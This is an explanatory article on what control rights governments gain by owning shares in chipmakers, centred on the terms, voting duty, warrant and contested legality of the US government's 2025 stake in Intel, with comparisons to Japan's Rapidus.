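# State shareholding in chipmakers and the control rights it confers

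## What a shareholder can decide in a chip company

State shareholding in chipmakers means that a government or one of its agencies owns shares in companies that design or manufacture semiconductors. Taiwan's government has held shares in TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, since the company's founding in 1987. The United States took a stake in Intel in August 2025, and in February 2026 the Japanese state became the largest shareholder of Rapidus, a young company that plans to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido. Governments care about such companies because armed forces and AI developers depend on advanced chips and very few firms can make them. How much a government can decide as an owner depends on company law, the kind of share it holds and any contract that came with the purchase.

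### Directors, managers and shareholders

Intel, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs a corporation's business unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. The board normally picks the chief executive and other senior managers, who make the daily decisions about what to build, what to charge and whom to sell to. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A director nominated by a government would owe the same duties and could not simply carry out the government's instructions.

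Shareholders vote on only a few matters. They elect the directors every year. By default, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Shareholders also vote on most mergers, on a sale of substantially all the company's assets and on changes to the charter. Only the board can propose a charter change, according to Open Casebook, a law-school text. The change then needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so unvoted shares count against it. A shareholder who dislikes a decision about daily business can only replace the directors, which is slow, and hope that the new ones choose different managers. A majority holder can seriously threaten to do this, but a holder of a tenth of the shares would need the support of other shareholders.

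A shareholding also brings little information. The Delaware Code lets a stockholder inspect minutes, papers that went to the board, annual accounts and a few other listed records, for a purpose reasonably related to an interest "as a stockholder". The list does not include order books or customer lists. A court can add specific records only if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that those records are essential. This right would probably be of little use to a government that wanted to know which customers were getting which chips, because the list is limited and enforcing export rules is hardly a stockholder's purpose.

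Rapidus falls under Japan's *Companies Act* (2005), which the Ministry of Justice publishes in English through Japanese Law Translation. The Act divides decisions between the board and shareholders in a similar way. In a company with a board, the board decides how to run the business and appoints the representative directors, who act in the company's name. The shareholders' meeting can decide only what the Act or the company's articles of incorporation (the Japanese counterpart of the charter) assign to it.

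The Act sets two main thresholds, as the text at Japanese Law Translation shows. An ordinary resolution, such as the election of a director, needs a majority of the votes at the meeting. A special resolution needs two-thirds of them. Companies need a special resolution to change the articles, to merge, to dissolve, or to transfer the whole business or a significant part of it. For both kinds, holders of a majority of the votes must normally attend. Two consequences follow:

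- A shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block any special resolution alone.
- A shareholder with two-thirds can pass one against everybody else, and can then rewrite the articles so that more decisions come before the shareholders' meeting.

The second power gives shareholders more control than it appears to. Shareholders in Delaware companies have no close equivalent, because the board must first agree to propose the amendment.

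### Kinds of share, and what each one does

An ordinary share (common stock, in American usage) carries one vote and the same dividend as every other ordinary share. A class share differs in its votes, its dividends or whether it can be converted into other shares. Both legal systems allow many variations. For example, a Delaware charter can let one class of stock elect its own directors and give those directors more than one vote each on the board.

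A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto specified company decisions, however few votes it otherwise has. Japan's Companies Act allows a company's articles to require the separate consent of one class of shareholders for specified decisions. If the state is the only holder of that class, none of those decisions can pass without its consent. They can include decisions of the board as well as those of the shareholders' meeting, so a Japanese golden share could legally give its holder considerable control over how the business is run, depending on what the articles specify. For Rapidus, a panel of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) recommended a veto over important matters such as dissolution and changes to the articles.

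A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price, sometimes only if a stated event occurs. It carries no vote until the holder uses it. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the US government can use its Intel warrants only if Intel's holding in its own foundry business falls below 51%. A voting agreement is a contract that requires a shareholder to vote in a certain way. Under its agreement with Intel, the US government must vote its shares as the board recommends, with some exceptions. A passive stake is a shareholding without a board seat, special information rights or the freedom to vote as the holder chooses.

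Alder Chips, an invented company, has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each. Its board wants to sell the company's only factory, which is nearly everything it owns, to a foreign buyer, but the government objects.

Suppose first that the government holds ten of the 100 shares and wants to block the sale. If Alder is a Delaware company, the sale needs 51 votes, so the government needs the holders of another 40 shares to vote against it or not vote. If Alder is Japanese, the sale needs two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. With every share present, 34 votes against are enough to block it, so the government needs 24 from other shareholders. With only 60 shares present, 21 are enough, so it needs 11. The government's ability to block the sale with a tenth of the shares therefore depends on the voting threshold and turnout. If it has signed an agreement to vote with the board, and the board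 supports the sale, it must cast its ten votes in favour.

If the government holds a single golden share with a veto over any sale of Alder's factory, it can block a sale even if every other shareholder wants one. But it cannot use the veto to make Alder invest in the factory, and if Alder responds to a blocked sale by leaving the machines idle, the veto may not cover that.

In the third case the government owns no shares. It gave Alder a grant, and in return Alder promised to repay the money if it sold the factory without the government's consent. This clause makes a sale more expensive but does not forbid it, so the board can still sell if the price covers the repayment. A contract could also prohibit the sale outright, and a court might enforce that prohibition.

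Routine decisions, however, don't go to a shareholders' meeting. If Alder has too little capacity and must choose which of two customers gets the next quarter's output, the ten votes can't affect the choice. The golden share helps only if its list includes supply contracts, and even then the government could block a sale to one customer but not require a sale to the other. A contract clause that reserves a fifth of output for named buyers would settle the matter directly.

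Delaware law gives management of a company to its board, but it also lets the company promise a shareholder a say over board decisions by contract. Such contracts were in doubt for a time. In 2024 the state's Court of Chancery struck down parts of an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, a say over many of the board's decisions. The legislature responded with section 122(18), which allows such agreements with stockholders so long as the charter could lawfully have contained the same terms (Baker Donelson, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). The Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 without reaching the merits, because the plaintiff had sued too late, nine years after the signing (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026). Under the statute, a Delaware company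 can now grant a government shareholder something close to a veto without issuing a golden share.

### Designers, foundries and the order book

A chip designer decides what a chip does and may also make it. A foundry is a company, or part of one, that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, the best-known seller of AI processors, designs chips but owns no chip factories, while TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others. Intel designs its own processors, makes many of them, and offers to manufacture chips for other companies. Rapidus intends to operate as a foundry.

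A foundry's commitment to a customer begins long before delivery. The foundry gives designers a process design kit, a package of rules and models that describes what its factory can make. The designer fits its circuits to that kit, pays for test chips and hands over a final layout, which the foundry uses to make the masks for printing the pattern onto silicon wafers. Much of this work suits only one factory's process, so a designer that switches foundries has to redo a large part of it. Customers place volume orders once trial runs yield enough working chips per wafer, usually after supplying forecasts months earlier. Large customers often secure capacity further ahead by paying in advance or promising to buy a minimum quantity, and the foundry orders equipment partly on the basis of those promises.

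METI's timetable for Rapidus lists an early design kit for evaluation in the second half of fiscal 2025, the full kit a year later, and mass production of 2-nanometre chips a year after that. When the ministry's panel reviewed the plan, it had an idea of the likely customers and order volumes, but Rapidus had not yet reached the stage at which customers commit.

Chipmakers and their customers largely settle customer allocation (which customers get scarce production capacity, how much and when) in contracts they sign before the chips are made. If demand then exceeds the plan, sales and operations managers normally decide who waits, and the chief executive steps in for the biggest accounts. Shareholders do not normally make either decision under company law.

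An on-chip security feature is a function built into a chip that can, for example, verify its location or restrict its use. The chip's designer generally adds it at the design stage by setting aside circuits, typically a protected block that stores a secret key, and writing the firmware (low-level software) that uses them. The foundry manufactures whatever the layout contains, but it can play a smaller part by offering customers ready-made security circuits or writing a unique key into each chip during testing. After the sale, the designer can still change some functions through firmware updates if the hardware allows it. A shareholder in Intel therefore owns part of the company whose engineers would have to add the feature to Intel's own chips, while at a pure foundry those engineers work for the foundry's customers.

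Compute controls are rules on who may buy, export or use the chips that train and run advanced AI. The most prominent are US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most capable AI chips to China, and it has changed the limits several times since. Chips are an attractive point of control because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and hardware shipments are easier to trace than copied files. These rules apply to a seller whether or not a government owns shares in it.

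### Five routes to getting a company to act

A state that wants something from a chipmaker has five routes to it.

1. It can vote its shares, to elect directors or to help pass or defeat a resolution.
2. It can veto a decision, if it holds a golden share or another class share whose terms cover that decision.
3. It can rely on contract terms, that is, promises the company made in return for something. A share purchase is one occasion for such promises; a grant, a loan or a large order will do as well.
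4. It can use law and regulation, such as an export licence requirement, which bind a company regardless of who owns it.
5. It can apply informal pressure: a minister's telephone call, public criticism of a chief executive, a hint about the next subsidy.

Only votes and vetoes always come from shares. A government that owns no shares can still use the other routes, although a shareholding may make some of them easier. Informal pressure is the hardest to assess, since it leaves few documents and governments also pressure companies in which they have no stake.

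A government often influences a chipmaker in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a result. Intel's warning to investors listed the government's shares and their votes separately from the government's "substantial additional powers with respect to the laws and regulations" that affect the company. A useful check is whether the government could have done the same thing before it bought the shares.

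## The terms of the US stake in Intel

The US government holds its Intel shares under the Warrant and Common Stock Agreement, which Intel and the Department of Commerce signed on 22 August 2025. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that court papers show the department pressured Intel to accept the agreement, and that a judge will hear a case about the stake on 10 December 2026. The agreement gives Commerce many shares but very little say over Intel. The clause most likely to affect the company's decisions is a warrant that makes it expensive for Intel to sell control of its foundry business.

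### What each side gave

The government paid with money it had already promised to Intel. Most of it was the unpaid part of Intel's grant under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds domestic chip production and research. The rest was for Secure Enclave, a programme that pays Intel to make chips for defence and intelligence use. In return, Intel agreed to issue the warrant and 433.323 million ordinary shares, with the shares issued in two batches.

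| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.583 million, issued at closing | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3.175 billion | 158.740 million, in escrow | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

The deal closed on 27 August 2025. Intel received all of the grant money that day and issued the first batch of shares. It put the second batch in escrow and must release one share to Commerce for every $20 it receives in Secure Enclave payments. Commerce has no vote, dividend or other right in these shares while they are in escrow.

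Shares have left escrow slowly. On 20 March 2026, 149,438,785 were still in escrow, according to Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Only 9.3 million had been released, which at $20 each corresponds to about $186 million, or 6% of the Secure Enclave money.

If shares remain in escrow when the programme's payment period ends, Commerce gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the other half, whatever the reason for the missing payments. If two shares are left at a market price of P and the last $40 arrives, Intel gives up shares worth 2P and receives $40. If the money never arrives, Intel gives up one share, worth P, and receives nothing. Intel's other stockholders gain from the payment only when P is below $40. Above that price, considering this clause alone, they would do better if the money never came, while the government would do better by paying. Intel's earnings from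 the programme and the government's need for the chips probably matter far more to both sides than this incentive.

The fixed price has also distorted Intel's accounts. The stock that Intel would have to hand over for $20 a share became more valuable as the share price rose in the first half of 2026. Intel (2026) recorded a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion on the escrowed shares for those six months, out of a total net loss of $15.1 billion.

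### The grant conditions the government gave up

Before the share deal, Commerce influenced Intel's building plans through the direct funding agreement, the November 2024 contract that set the conditions of the CHIPS Act grant. It offered up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon and tied payments to milestones. On the day the share deal closed, the two sides rewrote that contract. Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025) removed:

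- the schedule of milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment;
- the government's right to part of each project's free cash flow above set thresholds;
- the duty to report to Commerce on the projects;
- most of Intel's promises about how it would carry them out, including workforce rules that went beyond the law.

Under the amendment, a project now counts as complete once Intel's total spending on all the projects reaches the maximum grant. Intel certified that it had already spent $7.865 billion, so the Ohio project was complete under the contract in August 2025, whether or not its factory could produce chips. The contract still includes the right to reclaim money for an unfinished project, but the new definition leaves few cases in which it could apply.

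Intel may also move grant money between projects, as long as no project ends up with more than $3 billion. For instance, it could move all $1.5 billion for Ohio to the Arizona factory that the contract calls Fab 62. That factory's own award is $1.29 billion, so its total would be $2.79 billion.

Some conditions remain. Intel may not spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on certain foreign owners, foreign expansion and joint research. If Intel breaks these conditions, Commerce may be able to reclaim some or all of the money.

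Intel said ending the repayment and profit-sharing terms would create "permanency of capital", and a company planning factories years ahead can reasonably want money it won't have to return. But the government gave up its most direct means of influencing where and when Intel builds. Under the old contract, it could withhold the next payment if Intel missed a milestone. Its shares give it no comparable power, because stockholders don't vote on building schedules.

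### Board seats, information and resale

Intel's announcement called the stake "passive ownership, with no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The agreement achieves this mostly by omitting any clause that would give Commerce a director, an observer at board meetings, a veto or access to internal figures. Commerce still has the narrow right to inspect records that Delaware law gives every stockholder. Since the amendment ended Intel's reports to Commerce on the grant projects, Commerce as an investor now learns little more about Intel's factories than other investors do. It may learn more as a Secure Enclave customer or as a regulator.

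Intel lets a stockholder who has held 3% of the shares for three years nominate candidates for up to a fifth of the board on the company's own ballot. Commerce could qualify in August 2028, but the agreement requires it to vote against any candidate the board does not recommend, including its own nominees.

The agreement does not stop the government from buying more Intel shares on the stock market. The government could vote those shares as it chose, because the duty to vote with the board covers only the shares that Commerce gets under the agreement or the warrant.

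Commerce could not sell any shares before 27 August 2026, a year after closing. Since then it has been able to sell only through "broadly-syndicated offerings", in which a group of banks sells to many investors, or through a similar government auction. It therefore cannot sell the whole stake privately to a chosen buyer, such as a friendly investor or one of Intel's rivals. It may borrow against the shares, and Intel must help with the paperwork.

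Intel must also help with up to two underwritten sales a year, in which banks commit to buying the shares and reselling them. Each sale must cover at least 15% of all the shares and warrant shares in the deal, or about 101 million. Intel's board can delay a sale that it believes would seriously harm the company, for up to 45 days at a time and 90 days in any year. These terms let the government sell its stake gradually and in public, but would make it hard for the government to use a sudden sale as a threat.

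### The duty to vote with the board

Section 4.6 of the contract Intel filed contains the voting agreement. The Commerce Department must attend every stockholders' meeting, in person or by proxy, so that its shares count towards the quorum. It must vote for every candidate and proposal the board recommends and against all others. Without the board's approval, it may not support an outside investor who seeks stockholders' written consents instead of calling a meeting.

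Commerce may vote as it likes in three situations.

Commerce can vote against an action that would break the agreement, even if the board recommends it. For example, Intel has promised not to merge into another company unless that company takes over its obligations to Commerce, so Commerce could vote against a merger with a buyer that refused. This exception is fairly clear because a court can compare the proposed action with the agreement's text.

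The clause covers any vote "seeking to reject, disclaim, unwind, terminate or otherwise materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the federal government. For example, if the board recommended a merger with a foreign company that intended to stop making chips for the Pentagon, Commerce could oppose the merger.

A harder case is the re-election of a director whom the administration dislikes. Intel could argue that an ordinary election is not meant to damage the relationship, and that the words "reject", "unwind" and "terminate" refer to real breaks in it. Commerce could reply that the relationship would in fact suffer. Because the government is one of the two parties to the relationship, it can partly decide how much a vote will damage that relationship. Intel's reading seems to fit the wording better, but the agreement does not say who decides.

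Commerce could vote against a proposal that would seriously hinder Intel from keeping its promises, such as one to cut the number of shares its charter allows it to issue from ten billion to 5.2 billion. About 5.02 billion shares were outstanding in March 2026 and another 149 million were in escrow, so the cut would leave room for only about 30 million more, far too few to cover the warrant. Intel has also promised to keep enough shares in reserve, so the exception for breaches of the agreement would probably apply too.

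A further proviso may be wider than all three. Commerce never has to vote in a way that is inconsistent with "applicable Laws", and the agreement's definition of "Laws" includes guidelines, administrative orders and even requests from government bodies, "whether or not having the force of law". On a literal reading, another part of the administration could issue a guideline on how federal agencies should vote their shares, and Commerce could follow it instead of Intel's board. Intel would answer that this reading makes Commerce's promise meaningless, because the government could write its own excuse for not keeping it. A court might well agree, but Intel would have to sue, probably after the meeting was over. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain".

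### How the terms could change

Commerce may amend the agreement without Intel's consent "to the extent required to comply with" later changes in "applicable federal statutes". This wording is narrower than Intel's description to investors, which called it a power to adapt to changes in federal law. Congress would have to pass a law that required the change, so an executive order or a new regulation would not be enough. If a law merely allowed federal agencies to vote freely, Commerce would still have to vote with the board.

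If Congress ordered every agency that owns shares in a chipmaker to vote them according to the agency's own judgment of national security, Commerce could delete the voting duty from the agreement. If Congress instead required a government director at every such company, Commerce could probably rewrite the agreement to ask for one. But Commerce's power to get a director would then come mostly from the new law, which Congress could pass whether or not the agreement had an amendment clause. The clause mainly protects Commerce from breaking its contract when it obeys Congress.

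This power does not extend to the warrant, which has its own amendment clause and needs the written consent of both sides.

The easier way to end the government's passivity is by agreement. Intel and Commerce can change any term in a document signed by both, and the agreement does not require a stockholder vote. A future administration that wanted a board seat would need to persuade Intel's management and board, not Congress. Even if it could vote its shares freely, it would have only the influence of a holder with 5% to 9% of the shares, depending on how many had left escrow.

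### The 2026 annual meeting

On 13 May 2026, Intel held its first annual meeting since the US government became a stockholder. The agenda included a request from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with 1,778 Intel shares, for a public report on Intel's business in China and the risks it creates. The request was awkward for the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls on chips and so might have been expected to welcome more information on the subject.

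Intel's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the company already published enough, that the proposal interfered with ordinary business and that its real aim was to push Intel out of China, the source of 24% of its revenue in 2025. A report would not have broken the agreement or ended any work for the government, so none of the exceptions plainly applied and Commerce had to vote against the proposal.

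The proxy statement lists the government as the holder of 433,323,000 shares, or 8.4%, with the sole power to vote them, but that total includes shares not yet released from escrow. On 20 March, 149,438,785 shares were still in escrow, which left 283,884,215. Since shares leave escrow but don't return, Commerce could have voted at most that number on 16 March, the record date for deciding who may vote. That is 5.65% of the 5,021,010,228 shares then outstanding.

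Intel had warned that the government might become its largest stockholder. Counting shares in escrow, the government had slightly more shares than Vanguard, a fund manager with 404.5 million. It probably had fewer votes than BlackRock, another fund manager, which had reported that it could vote 310 million shares, though that report dated from January 2024.

The table gives Intel's reported results in millions of votes. The last two columns show what the results would have been if the government's 283.9 million votes had been cast against the board's position instead of for it. For the election of directors, the table uses the result for Steve Sanghi, who received the fewest votes in favour.

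| Item | Board's position | For | Against | For, after the switch | Against, after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Sanghi as director | For | 2,943 | 282 | 2,659 | 566 |
| Choice of auditor | For | 3,723 | 238 | 3,439 | 522 |
| Executive pay (advisory) | For | 2,795 | 422 | 2,511 | 706 |
| Share awards for staff | For | 2,715 | 507 | 2,431 | 790 |
| Employee share purchases | For | 3,208 | 15 | 2,924 | 299 |
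| Report on China exposure | Against | 94 | 3,106 | 378 | 2,822 |
| Report on human rights checks | Against | 319 | 2,884 | 603 | 2,600 |
| Separate chair and chief executive | Against | 380 | 2,836 | 664 | 2,553 |

The government's votes could not have changed any of these results. The China proposal got about 2.9% of the votes, and the government's support would have raised that to about 12%. Even the closest result, on share awards for staff, would have changed only if about 1.1 billion votes had switched sides, almost four times as many as Commerce had and more than twice the full 433 million shares.

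Intel does not publish how each stockholder voted. Only 94 million votes supported the China report and another 30 million abstained, so Commerce can't have cast its whole block in favour or abstained with it. It either opposed the report, as the agreement required, or did not vote.

The stake could matter more in other votes than these results suggest. The items at an annual meeting generally depend on the votes cast, while under Delaware law a merger or a change to the charter generally needs a majority of all outstanding shares, which in March 2026 meant just over 2,510 million votes. If a merger had drawn the same support as the share awards, it would have passed with 2,715 million votes, including the government's. Without the government's votes, it would have failed with 2,431 million, even though more than three-quarters of the votes cast would still have been in favour.

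So the government's shares could decide a major transaction, and Commerce must normally vote them with the board. This gives Intel's board a reliable block of more than 5% in the votes that are hardest to win, and other stockholders who oppose a merger have to overcome it. If one of the exceptions applied, though, Commerce could withhold its support from a merger the board wanted, and in a close vote that might be enough to stop it.

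### The warrant on the foundry business

The warrant lets Commerce acquire up to 240,516,150 more shares at $20 each, but only after Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51%. An internal reorganisation does not count. Intel would give Commerce the difference between $20 and the market price of each share, rather than Commerce paying the $20. The market price is the average over the 15 trading days before Commerce uses the warrant. Intel can choose to pay in cash or in new shares of the same total value.

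At an average price of $100, the difference is $80 a share. For 240,516,150 shares, that comes to about $19.2 billion. If Intel chose to pay in shares instead, it would issue about 192.4 million.

| Average share price | Cost to Intel | New shares, if Intel pays in shares |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | Nothing | None |
| $30 | $2.4 billion | 80 million |
| $60 | $9.6 billion | 160 million |
| $100 | $19.2 billion | 192 million |
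| $140 | $28.9 billion | 206 million |

If Intel owned all of its foundry business and its shares traded at $100, it could sell 49% of the business without triggering the warrant, but selling 50% would expose it to a cost of $19.2 billion, or nearly $4 per outstanding share. An investor who wanted half the business would have to offer enough to cover that cost on top of what the stake is worth to Intel, so many would settle for 49% or give up.

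The penalty grows by about $240 million for each dollar that Intel's share price rises. If investors liked the sale and bid up the shares, the penalty would therefore increase. After the sale, Commerce could also wait for a higher price before using the warrant, provided it did so before the expiry date. The penalty is smallest, and the warrant gives the least protection, when Intel is struggling and its shares are cheap. That is also when a board is most likely to consider selling a foundry that loses money, and it is probably the situation the government had most reason to fear.

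The warrant also would not apply if Intel stopped developing new manufacturing processes or closed factories without selling any part of the business. If another company bought all of Intel, it would acquire the foundry too, but Intel would still own more than 51% of the foundry. The warrant would then become a right to whatever Intel's stockholders received in the merger. The contract also doesn't define "foundry business" in any detail, so a sale of stakes in individual factories could lead to a dispute.

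The warrant expires on 27 August 2030, five years after its issue. Intel would owe nothing under it for a sale completed the next day. But if Intel signed a deal in 2029 and scheduled its completion for just after the warrant expired, Commerce might argue that Intel had broken its promise not to evade the warrant's terms.

Exercising the warrant would give the government more votes only if Intel paid in shares rather than cash. With Intel's stock at $100, payment in shares would raise Commerce's votes from 5.65% to about 9% on the March 2026 figures, and the duty to vote with the board would cover the new shares too.

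### The stake's present size and value

Intel calculated the 9.9% stake it announced in August 2025 by dividing the 433.3 million new shares by the 4,377 million that existed before the deal. With the new shares included in the total, the government's full entitlement was about 9.0%. Its share has since fallen because Intel has issued more stock. Intel had 5,026 million shares outstanding in mid-April and 5,043 million at the end of June (Intel, 2026). If the number of shares in escrow had not changed since March, the government's full entitlement in June was about 8.3%, and it held about 5.6% of the votes.

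SiliconANGLE's *Intel to launch $15B stock sale amid AI boom, advanced packaging demand* (2026) describes a $15 billion sale of new stock that Intel announced in August 2026. The sale would reduce the government's full entitlement to about 8.1% at $100 a share (150 million new shares), or about 8.0% at $60 (250 million). The agreement does not protect the government's shares from this kind of dilution, but the warrant has some protection. If Intel issues stock for less than 95% of the market price, the number of warrant shares generally goes up and the $20 price goes down.

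The government still appeared to hold its shares in early November. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at Intel's record closing price on 22 June and at about $24 billion on 6 November. This was a press estimate, not a share register entry, and it included shares in escrow the government had not yet earned. The later figure implies a share price of about $55. At that price, the shares Commerce held outright, by the March count, were worth about $16 billion. Commerce had released about $5.9 billion in promised funds for them.

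At that price, selling a majority of its foundry business would have cost Intel about $8.5 billion under the warrant. If Commerce sells its shares, the new owners can vote as they please, because the voting duty binds only Commerce.

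## How the Intel stake was obtained and whether it is lawful

The Commerce Department signed its agreement with Intel on 22 August 2025, 15 days after President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive resign. An Intel stockholder, Richard Paisner, has since asked a court to cancel the shares, arguing that no law allowed Commerce to take them. The court has not ruled. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the papers in his lawsuit, which contain both Intel's records and Paisner's interpretation of them.

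### August 2025

Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) recounts that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors in December 2024 that the CHIPS Act grant contract was "ironclad". Trump returned to office the next month. In March 2025 he told Congress that the Act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and set up an office inside Commerce to negotiate "much better deals" with the companies it funded. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the administration put the rest of Intel's grant money on hold to renegotiate. By 28 June Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grant and had asked for another $850 million that it had earned.

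On 5 August Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about the Chinese investments of Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive since March. Cotton doubted that Intel could meet the security conditions of its grant. Two days later Trump called Tan "highly conflicted" and demanded his immediate resignation, as Lichtenberg reported in *Trump accuses Intel CEO of being ‘highly conflicted,’ demands resignation* (2025).

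Tan met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House on 11 August. Trump then praised Tan and said that he and the two secretaries would bring suggestions the following week, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump holds high-stakes meeting with Intel CEO after calling for his resignation* (2025).

Accounts differ on where the idea of a stake came from. Trump later said he had told Tan at the meeting that the United States should get 10% of Intel, and that Tan had replied that he would consider it. On 22 August Trump put it more bluntly, saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion (GBH, 2025). According to Calcalist, Lutnick said Tan had told him before the White House meeting that he did not want the grant money. Neither man explained why. If Lutnick is right, Intel may have been open to a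 different arrangement before Trump asked for one, though not necessarily to giving up a tenth of its stock.

Intel's board met on 14, 20 and 22 August. Between the first two meetings, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, orally offered to have the government release $8.9 billion in return for about a tenth of Intel's shares. Lutnick was by then describing the plan in public. He spoke of non-voting shares, according to an Ars Technica story reposted in Slashdot's *Trump Confirms US Is Seeking 10% Stake In Intel*. The board approved the deal on 22 August, and Intel announced it that day.

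Trump wrote that the United States "paid nothing for these Shares" and valued them at about $11 billion, as Rosciglione (2026) notes in *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. On 25 August he posted "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". The posts are awkward for the government, which now has to defend the agreement as a real exchange.

### What Intel's records show

When Paisner's complaint became public in March 2026, long passages about the board's discussions were blacked out. In November WIRED reported on newly readable versions of the papers, and Stan and TechSpot summarised its findings.

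According to Intel's notes from a call between Shapiro and the company's finance chief, Shapiro warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce a deal on these terms that Friday. According to a summary of his remarks given to the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict.

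He also suggested that the directors weigh the value of the administration's support, including with customers. For a company trying to build a foundry business, this support could be worth more than the money. No ordinary investor could offer it, since it depended on the government's influence over other companies.

According to the minutes, the directors found the proposed economic terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". They approved the deal two days later.

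Intel's records of the calls are strong evidence in some respects, because its people wrote them at the time and the company, which is now defending the agreement, has little reason to exaggerate the pressure. But they give only Intel's side, and the public has seen them mainly through press reports. The White House and Commerce did not respond to WIRED. Shapiro's remark about consequences could have been a threat, or a lawyer's honest admission that he did not know what the president would do. The directors had reason to worry in either case, because Trump had just tried to remove their chief executive and Commerce was withholding billions of dollars.

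Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Shapiro's warning does not rule this out, since a negotiator can call an offer final and then improve it. The words "in their current form" also suggest that the directors hoped for changes. The exchange of about $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the company seems to have stayed the same from Shapiro's offer to the signed agreement, so the improvements were probably in timing and conditions. These still mattered to a company that had lost $19 billion in 2024.

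### Commerce's authority to take shares

*Paisner v. Tan* is mainly a derivative suit, in which a stockholder brings a claim that belongs to the company. The defendants are Intel's directors, Lutnick, and the Commerce Department. The plaintiff's broadest argument is that Commerce had no power to make the deal.

Paisner argues that a federal agency needs permission from Congress to become part-owner of a public company. He says that the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees to encourage chip production, and that neither it nor any other law authorises Commerce to take stock in these circumstances. He concludes that the agreement is void, even if Intel got a good price.

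Congress has given some other bodies the power to own shares. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, names the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration, and adds that Congress supported the creation of In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that the CIA started. Taylor-Kale says earlier governments used the CHIPS Act and similar laws for subsidies, grants and loans, and calls the move to shareholding "potentially illegal". The three examples support Paisner's argument because they suggest that Congress says so when it wants an agency to own shares. They don't settle the matter, since a broadly worded law can allow share ownership without mentioning it.

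The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to a Daily Journal report that TechSpot cites. The dispute before the court is therefore partly about whether the Act lets Commerce ask for something in return for an award and, if so, whether it can ask for stock.

The government could point out that the original grant contract already entitled it to part of each project's cash flow, which gave Commerce a share of Intel's success without owning any of the company. Paisner could answer that a claim on a project's cash is a condition of a grant, while stock makes the government a part-owner of the whole business, including parts the grant never funded. He could add that Commerce asked for the stock nine months after signing the grant contract. A power to set conditions before making an award does not obviously include a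 power to add new ones afterwards, although both sides can normally agree to change a contract.

Paisner also cites Intel's warning to investors, when it announced the deal, that a court, Congress or the executive branch might later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". He says the board had no legal opinion certifying that the agreement was lawful. The warning shows that Intel saw a risk, but companies disclose many risks that never materialise, so it is weak evidence about what the law means.

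### What Intel received for its shares

Paisner's second argument is that Intel gave the government stock in return for money the company already had or would have received anyway. In contract law, a promise to do what one already owes usually doesn't count as giving something new in exchange. He therefore accuses the directors of waste, which means giving away company assets for no meaningful return.

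The strength of this argument differs between the two sources of money. At Trump's valuation of $11 billion for all the shares, the first batch was worth about $7 billion, and Intel received $5.695 billion for it. At the end of June, Intel was owed only $850 million that it had already earned under the grant contract. It may have earned more by late August, but much of the remainder still depended on future milestones. The new agreement gave Intel the full amount at once and removed those conditions, a benefit that fits the defendants' account of what the board won.

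The exchange of stock for the Secure Enclave money is harder to defend. Intel agreed to give the government stock as the payments arrived, but the government promised only to make them on the existing terms, with no faster payment or easier conditions. At the same valuation, that stock was worth about $4 billion. The defendants can reply that the agreement was a single bargain and that a court should not assess each part separately. Courts generally require only that a party received something of value and do not ask whether it was enough.

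Intel could also have tried to enforce its old contract. Paisner says the directors failed to consider refusing the offer, finding other finance or pursuing legal claims for the money. But a lawsuit against the government could have taken years while Intel was paying for factories. The directors might reasonably have preferred $5.7 billion within days to a stronger legal right to the same money later. Even if their decision was sensible, Paisner's criticism of their process would still have merit if they never discussed the alternatives. Much of what he says about those discussions is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

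The later rise in Intel's share price doesn't resolve the argument. By TechSpot's figures, the stock closed at $57.40 in late November 2026, almost three times the average price the government paid. Other stockholders gained too, but the government's new shares reduced their portion of the gain. In any case, a court would judge the directors mainly on what they knew in August 2025.

### The directors' interest in the deal

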